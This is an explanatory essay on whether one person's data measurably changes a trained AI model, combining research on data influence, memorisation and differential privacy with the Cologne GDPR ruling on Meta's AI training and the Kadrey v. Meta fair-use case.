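# Does one person's data matter to a trained AI model? Measurements and their use as legal evidence

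## What does it mean for one person's data to matter to a model?

Machine learning makes software from examples rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the software handles the examples well. Those numbers, together with the formula that uses them, make up the model. The language models behind chatbots are trained on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and a good part of that text is by or about identifiable people. Models for hospitals are trained on patient records.

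Some regulators have taken positions that suggest no single person's data makes a difference to the finished model. The data protection authorities of Denmark and Hamburg hold that language models do not contain personal data, and the Danish authority likens a model to a statistical report, which gives only aggregated results. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reject the comparison because models memorize some of their training text. Much of the comparison's force comes from the assumption that what one person adds shrinks toward nothing as more people's data comes in. Testing that assumption requires a definition of what one person "adds", which depends on how training works.

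### How examples become parameters

The model's adjustable numbers are called parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a small language model from Google that has one billion of them. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, and Google trained it on sequences of 1,024 tokens.

For each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The loss is a number for how badly it did: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training procedure then works out, for every parameter, which small change would lower the loss, and moves all the parameters a little in that direction. It does this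 for a small random batch of passages at a time. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the step in a form that comes down to this:

new parameters = old parameters − (step size ÷ batch size) × sum of the loss slopes of the passages in the batch

One person's passage is a single term in that sum whenever it is in the batch. Its effect spreads over many parameters and mixes with the effects of everyone else's passages. The size of that effect depends largely on how badly the model predicts the passage at that moment. A phrase that thousands of people use soon has a low loss, so one more copy changes the parameters very little, but a passage full of names and numbers that occur nowhere else keeps a high loss for longer, so it keeps having a larger effect.

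Two trainings on identical data also produce different models, because the parameters start at random values and the batches come in random order. This training randomness can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes further training of an existing model in runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting values and the order of the data. The scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 percentage points of sampling error in a 1,000-question test.

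### Training with and without

One person's contribution is whatever their data adds to the model. The way to find it is to train once with the data and once without, keep everything else the same, and compare. For a dataset D, a piece of data z, and any measurement one can take on a finished model:

contribution of z = measurement after training on D − measurement after training on D without z

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this quantity the influence of z. It measures only what would have been different if z had never been in the training data, not whether z can be found among the parameters.

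A single pair of trainings cannot settle this, because the two models would have differed even if both had included z. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the comparison as a statistical test. The model is trained many times with the data and many times without it, to see whether the two groups of results differ by more than training randomness alone would produce. Even then, an average can hide how consistent the effect is. In the paper's example, deleting one data point raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. A developer who retrains once should delete the first point, but a developer who retrains many times and keeps the best model gains more from deleting the second.

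All this repetition takes a lot of compute. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) states that a stable estimate for one removed example may take an extremely large number of trainings. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing 50 passages, one at a time, from a training set of just 1,024. With 50 random seeds, that took 2,550 trainings.

Researchers can train fewer models by using the same ones to test the effect of many people's data. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models for each comparison, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For any given patient, about 100 models had been trained on that patient's records and about 100 had not, so the same 200 models could be used to test the effect of every patient's records. As a control, the researchers also split the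 models at random, regardless of whose records were in the training data, and found no significant difference for any record.

In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) worked out a flaw in this shortcut for tests that detect training records. Models that draw their data from the same finite pool resemble each other more than they should. If each uses half the pool, the measured variance can be about half its true size. The gap between "with" and "without" then looks up to 1.4 times as wide, relative to the spread, as it really is.

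### An average and a table of surnames

The arithmetic is easier to see in an average than in a neural network. If one person in a group of a million earns $140,000 a year and the other 999,999 earn $40,000 on average, that person earns $100,000 more than the others' average. Including them raises the average by a millionth of that difference, from $40,000 to $40,000.10. In a group of ten million, the increase would be one cent. In general, including a person shifts the average by (x − m) ÷ n, where x is the person's income, m is the average income of everyone else, and n is the number of people including this one.

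Now suppose someone uses the same data to publish a table of average income by surname. If nobody else has this person's rare surname, its entry is $140,000, and removing this person removes the entry. Adding ten million people with other surnames doesn't change the entry. The formula still applies, but n is now the number of people with the surname, which here is one. This person's share would shrink only if the data included someone else with the same surname.

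Tables of real populations have many such entries. Americans reported 6.3 million different surnames in the 2010 census, and 3.9 million of those (62%) appeared only once, according to Tippett (2016) of Carolina Demography. Some were just odd variants of common names. The count covered about 295 million people, so those with a unique surname were only 1.3% of those counted. Most entries in a full table would therefore depend on a single person, even though almost everybody shares an entry with others. By 2020 the number of different surnames had reached 7.8 million, Newsday reported. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* leaves out every name with fewer than 100 occurrences, which keeps 156,621 surnames, about 2% of the total. The Bureau also alters the figures to prevent disclosure, which made some of them negative.

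The average and the surname table are both statistical reports that contain only aggregates. Comparing a model to a statistical report therefore doesn't show how much one person's data matters to the model.

### What to remove, what to measure, whose result to report

To call one person's contribution negligible, someone must choose what data to remove, what to measure, and whether to report the result for the average person or the most exposed one.

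The unit of contribution can be a passage, a document, or everything by or about a person. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *event-level privacy* with a single event as the unit, such as one transaction or one row of a table. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, describe units ranging from part of a document to all the patients of a hospital. In their example, a customer talks to a banking assistant many times, and the account number may come up in several conversations. Removing one conversation would then leave the number in the data.

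Removing all of one person's data would require every training example to be labeled with each person it concerns, which Ponomareva and colleagues say is essentially never the case. Accounts don't match people exactly, because a person may have two accounts or share one. Several members of a family may also each write about the same relative's illness. Experiments therefore usually remove documents or accounts, and they are likely to understate what a person adds when that person's information also appears elsewhere.

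The effect of removing a record from the training data can be a misleading guide to how easily the record can be extracted from a model. In an experiment reported in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025), the records whose removal made the least difference were the easiest to extract. The researchers trained 1,000 versions of a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 were made up of five nearly identical versions of each of 100 records. Including a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average. For a record with near-duplicates, the average was only 0.50, because training on the other versions had already produced much of that reduction. Yet when the models were given the questions, their answers matched the duplicated records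 far more closely, with an average overlap score of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for the unique ones.

The loss and the overlap score capture different senses of mattering. Four of these are worth keeping apart:

- General performance: how well the model does on new material that has nothing to do with the person.
- A particular output, for instance an answer about the person, or a diagnosis from their next X-ray.
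- Text that someone can recover from the model, word for word or nearly so.
- A detectable trace. A statistical test may show that a person's data was in the training set even if nothing readable ever comes out, and for a model trained only on cancer patients that alone reveals a diagnosis.

The same person's data can have no noticeable effect in one of these senses and an obvious effect in another. In the hospital experiment, each model was trained without half of the patients, yet the models' general performance hardly differed. Training on a patient's earlier records also made little difference, on average, to predictions for that patient's later records. For some records, though, the predicted probability of a condition moved by more than 70 percentage points.

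It also matters whose result is reported. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an outsider could detect that a patient's data was in the training set. Across all records the test did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost always right. The researchers scored each patient by their most detectable record, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient's data was in the training set.

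Averages of this kind can improve without anyone becoming safer. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a deliberately absurd program that outputs 1 if one particular record is in the training data and 0 if it is not. Averaged over a dataset of N records, a test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most 1/N. Adding records therefore makes the program look safer, even though it always reveals whether that one record is in the data. Aerni and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in ordinary image classifiers. According to Jälkö and colleagues' summary of the result, with false alarms held to 0.1%, detection could reach 99.9% for a single image while the average stayed at 4%.

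### A limit set in advance

Differential privacy sets a limit on the same comparison. The developer adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out one unit of data can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount. The limit holds for every possible dataset and every unit in it, including the most exposed. It also covers all four senses of mattering, because performance, answers, recovered text and detection tests all come from the finished model, and no computation on the model alone can weaken the guarantee. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that one form of bound applies to identifying a person, guessing a hidden characteristic, and reconstructing their data.

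This is an upper limit, not a measurement, so a person may add almost nothing even when the limit is loose. It also applies only to the unit the developer chose. If that unit is an account, the limit for a person with two accounts is about twice as loose.

Developers who train without such a limit, and still say that one person does not matter, are assuming that a person's contribution vanishes as the data grows. That is true of one person's effect on an average income, but not of a rare surname in a list of names. Training a language model has both kinds of effect, because it lowers the loss by picking up patterns that many people share and by fitting details that only one person supplied. Earlier work by Feldman and Zhang, which Knolle and colleagues cite, suggests that a model needs to memorize some individual records to perform at its best on data with many rare cases. If so, more data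 need not make the rare cases go away, because a larger collection also brings in new ones.

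## Where does the law ask how much one person's data counts?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any amount of personal data, from a single comment about an identifiable person to a database of millions. How much one person's data counts becomes a legal question only when a company uses the data without asking that person and has to justify doing so. American courts weigh a similar question in copyright cases between authors and companies.

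The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent. To rely on consent, a developer who collects text from the web would have to identify everyone mentioned in it and ask each of them. Johannes Müller-Westphal points out in DFN's *Infobrief Recht 10 2025* (2025), a legal newsletter for German research institutions, that even finding and notifying these people is usually impossible. Developers therefore tend to rely on Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a "legitimate interest" unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override that interest.

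### Interest, necessity and balancing

The European Data Protection Board brings together the national data protection authorities. In December 2024 it explained how this test applies to AI models. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a developer has to pass three steps:

- Interest: the developer pursues something lawful, states it clearly, and has a real and present interest in it. Building a chat assistant can qualify.
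- Necessity: the processing serves that interest, and no less intrusive way would do. Authorities should pay particular attention to how much personal data the developer uses and whether the amount is proportionate.
- Balancing: the interests and rights of the data subjects (the people whom the data is about) do not override the developer's interest. The result depends on the kind of data, the possible consequences and what people could reasonably expect. A developer can improve its position with safeguards that go beyond what the law already demands.

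One person's contribution can come up under both necessity and balancing, but it means something different in each. Necessity concerns what the data does for the developer, so the obvious measure is how well the model performs. Balancing concerns what the training does to the person, which depends on what the model can output about them and what outsiders can recover or detect. Knolle and colleagues' hospital experiments showed that the effect on the model's performance and the effect on the person can differ widely.

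### The Cologne case

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne was one of the first German courts to apply this test to AI training in detail. Meta had announced on 14 April 2025 that from 27 May it would train its AI on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including comments, photos and videos. The consumer organization of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an interim injunction on 12 May, and the court refused it on 23 May (case 15 UKl 2/25).

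Eleven days is a short time to decide a question about what a language model retains, and the judges made only a summary review. Meta had to prove that the training was necessary, but in interim proceedings a party only has to show that a fact is slightly more likely to be true than false. The court made its factual findings about the model and its risks under that standard.

Meta passed the first step easily. The judges accepted that it had a legitimate commercial interest in offering an assistant, adapted to regional customs, that answers in chats, helps plan holidays and drafts texts. They considered this interest present because training was about to begin.

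### Must every single data point be necessary?

The consumer organization argued that each data point must be necessary, and that Meta, with so much data, had not shown this. It also named less intrusive alternatives: anonymized data, synthetic data (text and images made by software), or only the "flywheel data" that arises when people use Meta's AI features.

The judges disagreed. According to the summary in *Update Datenschutz* (Moos, 2025), a set of lecture slides on recent rulings, the necessity test does not require anyone to question each individual data point. In the same part of the judgment, the judges reasoned that the EDPB had accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, and that demands nobody could meet would make that basis unusable.

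The court asked instead whether Meta needed a large body of regional data, and had no doubt that it did. García Vidal's *The use of personal data to train artificial intelligence systems* (2025) reports that the court considered anonymizing the data impracticable and thought that using only flywheel data would drastically reduce the usable volume. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta had credibly shown that it had examined synthetic data and found it less suitable. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* says the court accepted Meta's argument that the alternatives would lead to an "inferior product".

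In effect, the judges considered the contribution of the whole collection instead of each data point, and there is a good reason to do so. If removing any one of ten million posts makes no measurable difference to a model, a test applied post by post would exclude all ten million, and the model would lose everything it learns from them together. The same fact can also help the other side, since it is hard to argue that a post is necessary when it adds nothing measurable.

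A court can also ask whether a developer needs a particular kind of data, rather than one post or all of them. The Hamburg data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, accepted in principle that the training was necessary but had doubts about especially intrusive items such as license plates and credit card numbers. The judges thought Meta had addressed this concern by removing such identifiers. Testing whether a kind of data is necessary seems easier than applying the claimant's test, because a developer can compare models trained with and without a whole category of data.

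Moos notes that AI training is a special case and that single data points can be relevant elsewhere, for instance in forecasts. The two may be hard to separate, because a hospital model is trained on a large collection of data but also makes forecasts about individual patients, and a patient's own earlier records sometimes change those forecasts a great deal.

### What the judges put on each side of the scale

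The balancing step depended on what users could expect and how the training would affect them. The judges found that users could expect Meta to train AI only on posts from 26 June 2024 onward, the date it had given when it first announced its plans. For older posts, the judges relied on the fact that users could object or make their posts private.

The judges assessed the consequences objectively and in general, not for each individual case. Like an average, this approach can hide serious harm to a few people. But it suits this kind of lawsuit, because an association was seeking a ban on behalf of all users and no individual had described their own situation. The judges did separately consider children whose photos adults or schools had posted, and people who appear in someone else's posts.

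The interference seemed mild to the judges partly because the posts were already public and anyone could find them through search engines. The judges therefore did not generally expect disclosure to cause new social or professional harm. They also remarked that an AI system differs from a "data archive" because it usually consists only of parameters for calculating probabilities.

Although that remark resembles the view that models contain no personal data, the judges accepted a legally relevant risk that a model "remembers" such data, so that someone could reconstruct it or the model could output it. They added that an unforeseeable number of users would have access to the model, that the data on a single person was in many cases very extensive, and that data could be removed after training only to a limited extent.

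However, Meta had safeguards. The company said it would remove full names, email addresses, phone numbers, bank details, postal addresses and other identifiers. García Vidal notes that the court did not consider this removal anonymization, because the faces of identifiable people remain in the photos. Users could also object to the training.

### Lost in the mass of data

People who appear in other users' posts could not object themselves. If a friend uploaded a photo of someone, only the friend could object or make it private, and schools, clubs and companies could not object for their pages at all. For the people in these posts, the court relied heavily on the size of the training dataset.

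The court took its reasoning from a discussion paper by the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg. According to the paper, information that occurs only once in the training data, and that the developer does not train on repeatedly, will very probably get lost in the mass of data and not appear unchanged in an output. The court concluded that concrete harm to the people concerned was unlikely.

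This is a factual claim about extraction, and it assumes, among other things, that the information occurs only once. Someone with many friends on Instagram may appear in dozens of accounts, and the judges themselves had said that the data on individuals was often very extensive. Meeus and colleagues found that records with near-duplicates are easier to extract. The claim also covers only information reproduced "unchanged". A model that gives a person's illness or employer in new words has still disclosed it.

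A low probability of harm to each person can also mean that many people are harmed overall. If the chance of a model revealing something harmful about a given person is one in 100,000, it would happen to about 500 out of 50 million people.

The judges weighed the value to Meta of the whole collection of data against the low chance that any particular person would come to harm. They considered the whole collection because a ban would have stopped training on all of it, and they gave Meta's interest extra weight by citing the EU's declared aim of leading the world in trustworthy AI. A like-for-like comparison would set the value of the whole collection against the harm expected among everyone in it, or one person's risk against what that person's data adds. Meta might well win the first comparison too, but the judgment does not settle this because the judges had no estimate of how many people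 a model might expose.

DFN reports that the only danger the court saw to the people concerned was that the AI might later reproduce their data. This leaves out tests that detect whether someone's data was in the training set. The omission may be harmless for public Facebook posts, since most adult users in Europe who had public posts and did not object would be in the set anyway. It would be serious for a model trained only on patients with one disease, because a test showing that someone's data was in the set would reveal their diagnosis.

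The judges also had to consider that developers can hardly delete a person's data from a finished model. Meta told them that it would leave such data out of future training. The court accepted without a measurement that the information would then more or less fade, because the consumer organization did not rebut this in any detail. Researchers can test whether a trace of the data really fades during further training.

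### One sensitive item can be enough

Article 9 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for some data, under which how much one person's data counts hardly matters. It prohibits processing data that reveals such things as a person's health, religion or political opinions, unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so there is no test that weighs such an interest against the person's own.

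In July 2023, in another case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the prohibition covers a whole dataset if it contains even one sensitive item, the company collected it as a whole and cannot separate the sensitive data from the rest, and no exception applies. Read literally, this rule would block a training set with billions of posts because of one user's remark about a neighbor's depression.

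The Cologne judges had no doubt that Meta's data would contain sensitive items. An exception to the ban on processing sensitive data covered what users had publicly posted about themselves, but not what they had posted about others. For posts about others, the judges drew on an earlier ruling about search engines and held that the ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal, at least if the developer is not deliberately seeking sensitive data. They argued that a literal reading of the ban would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU, and that lawmakers could not have wanted that.

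heise online's *Cologne ruling* observes that the judges were not entirely sure of this themselves. They said they would consider referring the point to the Court of Justice in any main proceedings, an option they did not have in the interim case. Moos sympathizes with the aim of limiting Article 9 but places the court's argument on "thin ice". A removal request also presupposes that the neighbor knows about the post.

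### Objections to the ruling, and what came after

Law firms that advise companies mostly welcomed the decision. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) calls the reasoning compelling and gives weight to how unlikely anyone is to identify an individual, given the scale and structure of the data. Taylor Wessing is more cautious and warns that the ruling is no "free pass", because each company must show that its own use of data is necessary and that it has its own safeguards.

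The sharpest criticism of the judgment is Pesch (2025), *AI hot mess*, which argues that the court relied on assumptions instead of assessing the risk. Pesch is a law professor whose earlier work the judges had cited on the risk that models memorise personal data. The judgment does not mention Llama, the general-purpose model that Meta was training, or say what people would use it for. Personal data might be hard to extract from a search function on Instagram, but many others can build on Llama and probe it. Pesch also worries that a model that has learned a few facts about someone may generate false statements about them, a risk that the probability of word-for-word reproduction does not measure.

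Other objections concern the evidence. Meta supported its claims about its safeguards partly with statements by one of its managers. The court treated these as formal affirmations, which carry criminal penalties if false. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them involved on the claimant's side, told Pesch that the statements did not meet the formal requirements. The court also found support in the position of the Irish data protection authority, which supervises Meta in the EU. The authority had not prohibited the training and had asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked. The authority's press release, issued the night before the hearing, was a single page without legal reasoning.

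The same two people reported that the Hamburg commissioner, whose office had maintained in 2024 that language models are not personal data, abandoned that view at the hearing. The commissioner also announced urgent proceedings against Meta there, but dropped the plan after the judgment.

Pesch wants courts to demand real information about privacy risks, and argues that developers can get it lawfully by training and testing models for research purposes alone. This is practical, because a developer could train a model on the disputed data, test how much of that data the model outputs, and show a court the result before releasing anything. The test would not answer every question, because people using a released model try things the developer did not think of.

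The Cologne judgment is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but it decided only on the interim injunction. After the training had begun, a Dutch foundation applied for an interim injunction at the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein. The court dismissed the application on 12 August 2025 because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent, but it still commented on the law. Moos reports that it disagreed with Cologne about Article 9 and, also unlike Cologne, considered personal data to be in the model if personal data appears in the output. In copyright law, the regional court in Munich has held developers liable over works that their models had memorized, in LG München I (2025) and LG München I (2026).

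### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer can try to avoid the balancing test for the finished model by showing that the model is anonymous. The EDPB's standard for anonymity is far stricter than the Cologne court's standard for harm. The probability that someone extracts the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the probability that queries produce such data, intentionally or not. The assessment must cover all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

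Both probabilities must be insignificant "for any data subject", so the result depends on the most exposed person. A model that reliably reveals one person's phone number would fail the anonymity standard, even if it reveals nothing about the other ten million people in the training data. The average risk in that case is tiny, and a court that looks at consequences in general could still call it low.

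It is also hard to prove that a model meets the standard. A developer can attack its own model to try to detect whether a person's data was used in training, make the model repeat training text, or reconstruct records, and the EDPB counts such tests as evidence. But passing them shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. Differential privacy also covers untried attacks, but its limit would have to be tight enough to make the remaining probability insignificant, and the opinion gives no numerical threshold.

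The Cologne ruling is consistent with the opinion. The court treated the posts as personal data and considered whether Meta could justify training on them, while the opinion's anonymity standard applies to the finished model. If a developer trained on personal data unlawfully but can show that the model is now anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, so the original violation does not affect the later use.

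### Changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The balancing test would still apply, and developers would have to minimize the data they use, give people an unconditional right to object, and guard against the disclosure of data that a model has "residually retained". The Commission thus assumes that models can retain personal data. Another change would allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if the developer had tried to keep it out and could remove it only with disproportionate effort. This explicit exception would replace much of the Cologne court's argument about Article 9.

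Freshfields welcomed the package as a step toward legal clarity. The part that amends the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. That part does not change the legitimate-interest test. The GDPR amendments are in a separate bill and will have no effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them. The EDPB included guidelines on anonymization in its 2024–2025 work programme, and these would be the natural place to specify how small an "insignificant" probability has to be.

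### Fair use in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal counterpart to the GDPR, and its best-known lawsuits over training data concern copyright. Courts decide whether copying without permission is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Copyright protects the owners of texts. Someone whose illness a stranger describes in a blog post has no copyright in the post, so copyright law does not protect that person's privacy.

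In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books, which the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. On 25 June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that this training was fair use on the evidence presented. Meta had argued that no single book had economic value as training data, and an expert for the company estimated that one book changed the model's test performance by less than 0.06%.

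On the amount copied, Chhabria reasoned that it was reasonable for Meta to copy entire books because a whole book does more to train a model than half of it. A book's contribution, however small, therefore counted in Meta's favor, and the ruling did not depend on a single book's value being negligible. The plaintiffs had also claimed lost license fees, which could have put a price on each book. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so if that counted as market harm, the market-harm factor would favor the owner in every case.

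The evidence on reproduction clearly favored Meta. Llama produced no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to draw out training text.

Chhabria took a third kind of harm, "market dilution", much more seriously. A model trained on books can help people produce an endless number of competing books, which may flood the market even if none of them copies a sentence. He thought authors would often win with this argument, but the thirteen plaintiffs had barely raised it and had no meaningful evidence for it. Two days earlier, in a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup had dismissed the same concern by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing works. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a language model can produce far more than any pupil.

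To show dilution, an author would need to compare training with and without certain books. Removing only one author's book would show almost no effect, because the model could still write competing novels from what it had learned elsewhere. Chhabria made a broader comparison, between the threat to the market for these books if developers may copy them and the threat if they may not. This follows the Supreme Court's approach in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), which considered what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became unrestricted and widespread. Under that rule, a developer cannot defend itself by pointing out that one book makes no difference.

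The harm would still differ between authors. Chhabria doubted that AI-generated novels would greatly reduce Agatha Christie's sales, but thought they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

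## Would the model perform worse without one person's data?

Meta's argument that no single book had value for training Llama concerns general performance, which also matters most for the necessity step of the GDPR's test. When the measurement is the loss on new text, one person's contribution is called the leave-one-out effect:

leave-one-out effect = loss on new text without the person's data − loss on new text with it

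A positive number means that the model got worse without the data. The number is negative for some data, because a model also learns from spam and wrong answers. In a brief in *Kadrey*, Meta (2025) called it standard practice to test which kinds of text improve a model and which may make it worse.

### What a scaling law predicts

Training a large language model a second time for the sake of one person would be extremely expensive, but a scaling law gives an estimate. Researchers fit this kind of formula to the results of many smaller trainings and use it to predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. For a model of fixed size it comes down to

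loss = E + B ÷ D^β

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β are constants. Taking out d tokens raises the loss by

B ÷ (D − d)^β − B ÷ D^β = B × D^(−β) × [(1 − d/D)^(−β) − 1]

When d is a tiny part of D, the term in square brackets is almost exactly β × d/D, so

increase in loss ≈ β × B × D^(−β) × (d ÷ D)

Here B × D^(−β) is the part of the loss that more data could still remove, and d ÷ D is the person's share of all the tokens.

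*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) used more than 400 training runs to estimate the constants as B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Suppose one person wrote 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size Meta used for Llama 3. The person's share is one in 150 million, equivalent to about a twentieth of a second of a three-month training run. B × D^(−β) is 0.084, and multiplying it by β and by the person's share shows that leaving the person out raises the loss by about 0.00000000016.

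The constants are uncertain. The largest of those training runs used about 500 billion tokens, so applying the formula to 15 trillion is a long extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got constants that make the effect about half as large, but the effect is so small that this hardly matters.

A more important limitation is that the formula counts tokens but ignores their content. It treats the person's novel as interchangeable with 100,000 tokens by anyone else. This is the main reason the effect is so small, because the other 15 trillion tokens already cover nearly everything a model could learn from the novel about language in general. The assumption is reasonable for a test on ordinary web text. It could be badly wrong for a test in a small language if this person wrote 1% of everything available in it, because few other writers could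 make up for the loss.

### Why "no different from noise" is not zero

Random variation between training runs is far larger than this effect. If the losses of models trained on identical data had a standard deviation (typical spread) of only 0.001, that would still be about six million times the effect of the 100,000 tokens. If a developer repeatedly trained one model with the person's data and one without, the model without it would have the lower loss almost exactly half the time.

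Averaging over many trainings reduces the noise. A rule of thumb from statistics gives the number of trainings for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none:

trainings needed on each side ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between trainings ÷ effect)²

For the 100,000 tokens, this means training the model more than 600 trillion times with the data and as many times without it. No affordable experiment could distinguish this effect, or even one thousands of times larger, from zero, so a result "within the noise" mostly reflects the experiment's limited precision.

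### Meta's figure of 0.06%

Meta argued in an April 2025 brief that any individual book's contribution to a model's performance is "infinitesimally small and negligible", citing a declaration by its expert Ungar. The figure that became famous reached the public through a Vanity Fair article, quoted by Nicholas Vincent (2025), a computer scientist who studies the value of data. According to the article, one of Meta's expert witnesses stated that a single book changed a model's performance by "less than 0.06%" on standard benchmarks, "a meaningless change no different from noise". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models.

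Neither the quotation nor the brief's passage on the value of books explains how anyone measured this. They don't identify the model, the book or the benchmarks, or state how many times the expert repeated the training. "Adjusted" could mean that the model got better or worse. Vincent cites a criticism by the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, who argued that nobody can interpret such a number without knowing the model's size, the length of its training and the variation between experiments.

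The variation alone could account for the whole 0.06% figure. One common benchmark, BoolQ, has 15,942 yes-or-no questions according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua (2025), so 0.06% is fewer than ten questions. If a book really raised the score by 0.06 percentage points, and scores from identical trainings had a standard deviation of half a point, comparing one training with the book to one without it would make the book look harmful 47% of the time. That standard deviation is well below the spread in the further-training experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. By the rule of thumb, a proper test would need about 1,100 trainings with the book and as many without it.

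The typical effect is probably far below 0.06%. Meta trained the first two generations of Llama on Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books. If leaving out any one of them lowered performance by 0.06%, the individual losses would add up to more than 11,000%. The expert's figure is therefore plausible as an upper limit but too coarse to show what a typical book adds.

### One book and a whole library

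Meta also tested adding books in bulk, which had a visible effect. According to dev.ua, adding science, technology and fiction books to the training data improved Llama's result on BoolQ by 4.5%, and fiction alone improved it by 6%. The gain on another benchmark, SIQA, was 5.5%. Oddly, fiction alone helped more than a mix that included fiction, which may be because the other books diluted the benefit or because of training randomness again.

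Other internal results at Meta were less favorable. *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes one. In 2022, Meta had downloaded more than two million pirated books to find out whether such books were worth licensing. According to an internal message, results from December showed a "negligible" upside, while the legal limitations were significant. Meta did not train Llama on that copy, but within months it downloaded the books again and later used them for training. So the measured benefit of even millions of books together depended on the experiment.

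Meta argued that no market for training licenses could form because each book is worth so little to a developer. Its brief describes hundreds of thousands of negotiations with individual authors, each costing more than the book is worth. Vincent replies that the 0.06% figure matters only if every author would bargain alone. If everyone who creates data acted together, that group would be responsible for 100% of the model's performance. Statistics cannot determine the right group size for a market or a lawsuit, because that depends on how well people can organize. Vincent recommends measuring the value of whole economic sectors, companies and interest groups, and probably not of individual people or books.

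In a 2024 post in the newsletter Data Leverage about an interview with Meta's chief executive, Vincent accepted that the average effect of leaving out one person's or small organization's data is close to zero on the usual benchmarks. He compared creators to workers, whose wages often depend on collective bargaining as well as individual merit.

Some of Meta's own evidence supports this comparison. The brief distinguishes books from news archives and from Reddit, because a large publisher or platform can supply a lot of text in one deal. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) cites reports that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. Hardly any Reddit user's comments would be worth negotiating over individually, but they have a price when sold together. Bargaining power doesn't help someone whom strangers discuss on Reddit, because that person has no data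 to withhold and may simply want to be left out.

### How negligible effects add up

Adding up individual effects can greatly understate how much the data matters as a whole. Suppose a training set of 15 trillion tokens consists of 100,000 tokens from each of 150 million people. Under the scaling law, leaving out one person's data raises the loss by 0.00000000016, and the effects for all the people add up to about 0.024. Leaving out everyone's data would leave nothing to train on. A model that gives the same probability to each of 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of 10.4, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss below 2 for a large model trained on all the data. Training therefore lowers the loss by more than 8, and the individual effects add up to only about 0.3% of that.

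The rest is missing because each leave-one-out comparison removes one person while everyone else stays. The model can still learn most of what that person would have taught it from the others. As more people are removed, fewer remain to make up for each further removal. According to the formula, removing a random half of the people raises the loss by 0.018, about one and a half times the sum of their individual effects. Removing 99% raises it by 0.22, more than nine times the sum.

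These figures support the Cologne court's choice to ask whether Meta needed the whole collection instead of each single post.

### Sharing the credit

Economists have a standard way to divide a joint result among people who can partly replace each other, proposed by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953. Applied to a model, it assumes that contributors add their data one after another, and it measures how much each addition improves the model. The same person's data may help a lot if added early but not at all if added after similar data. A person's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding their data, taken over all possible orders.

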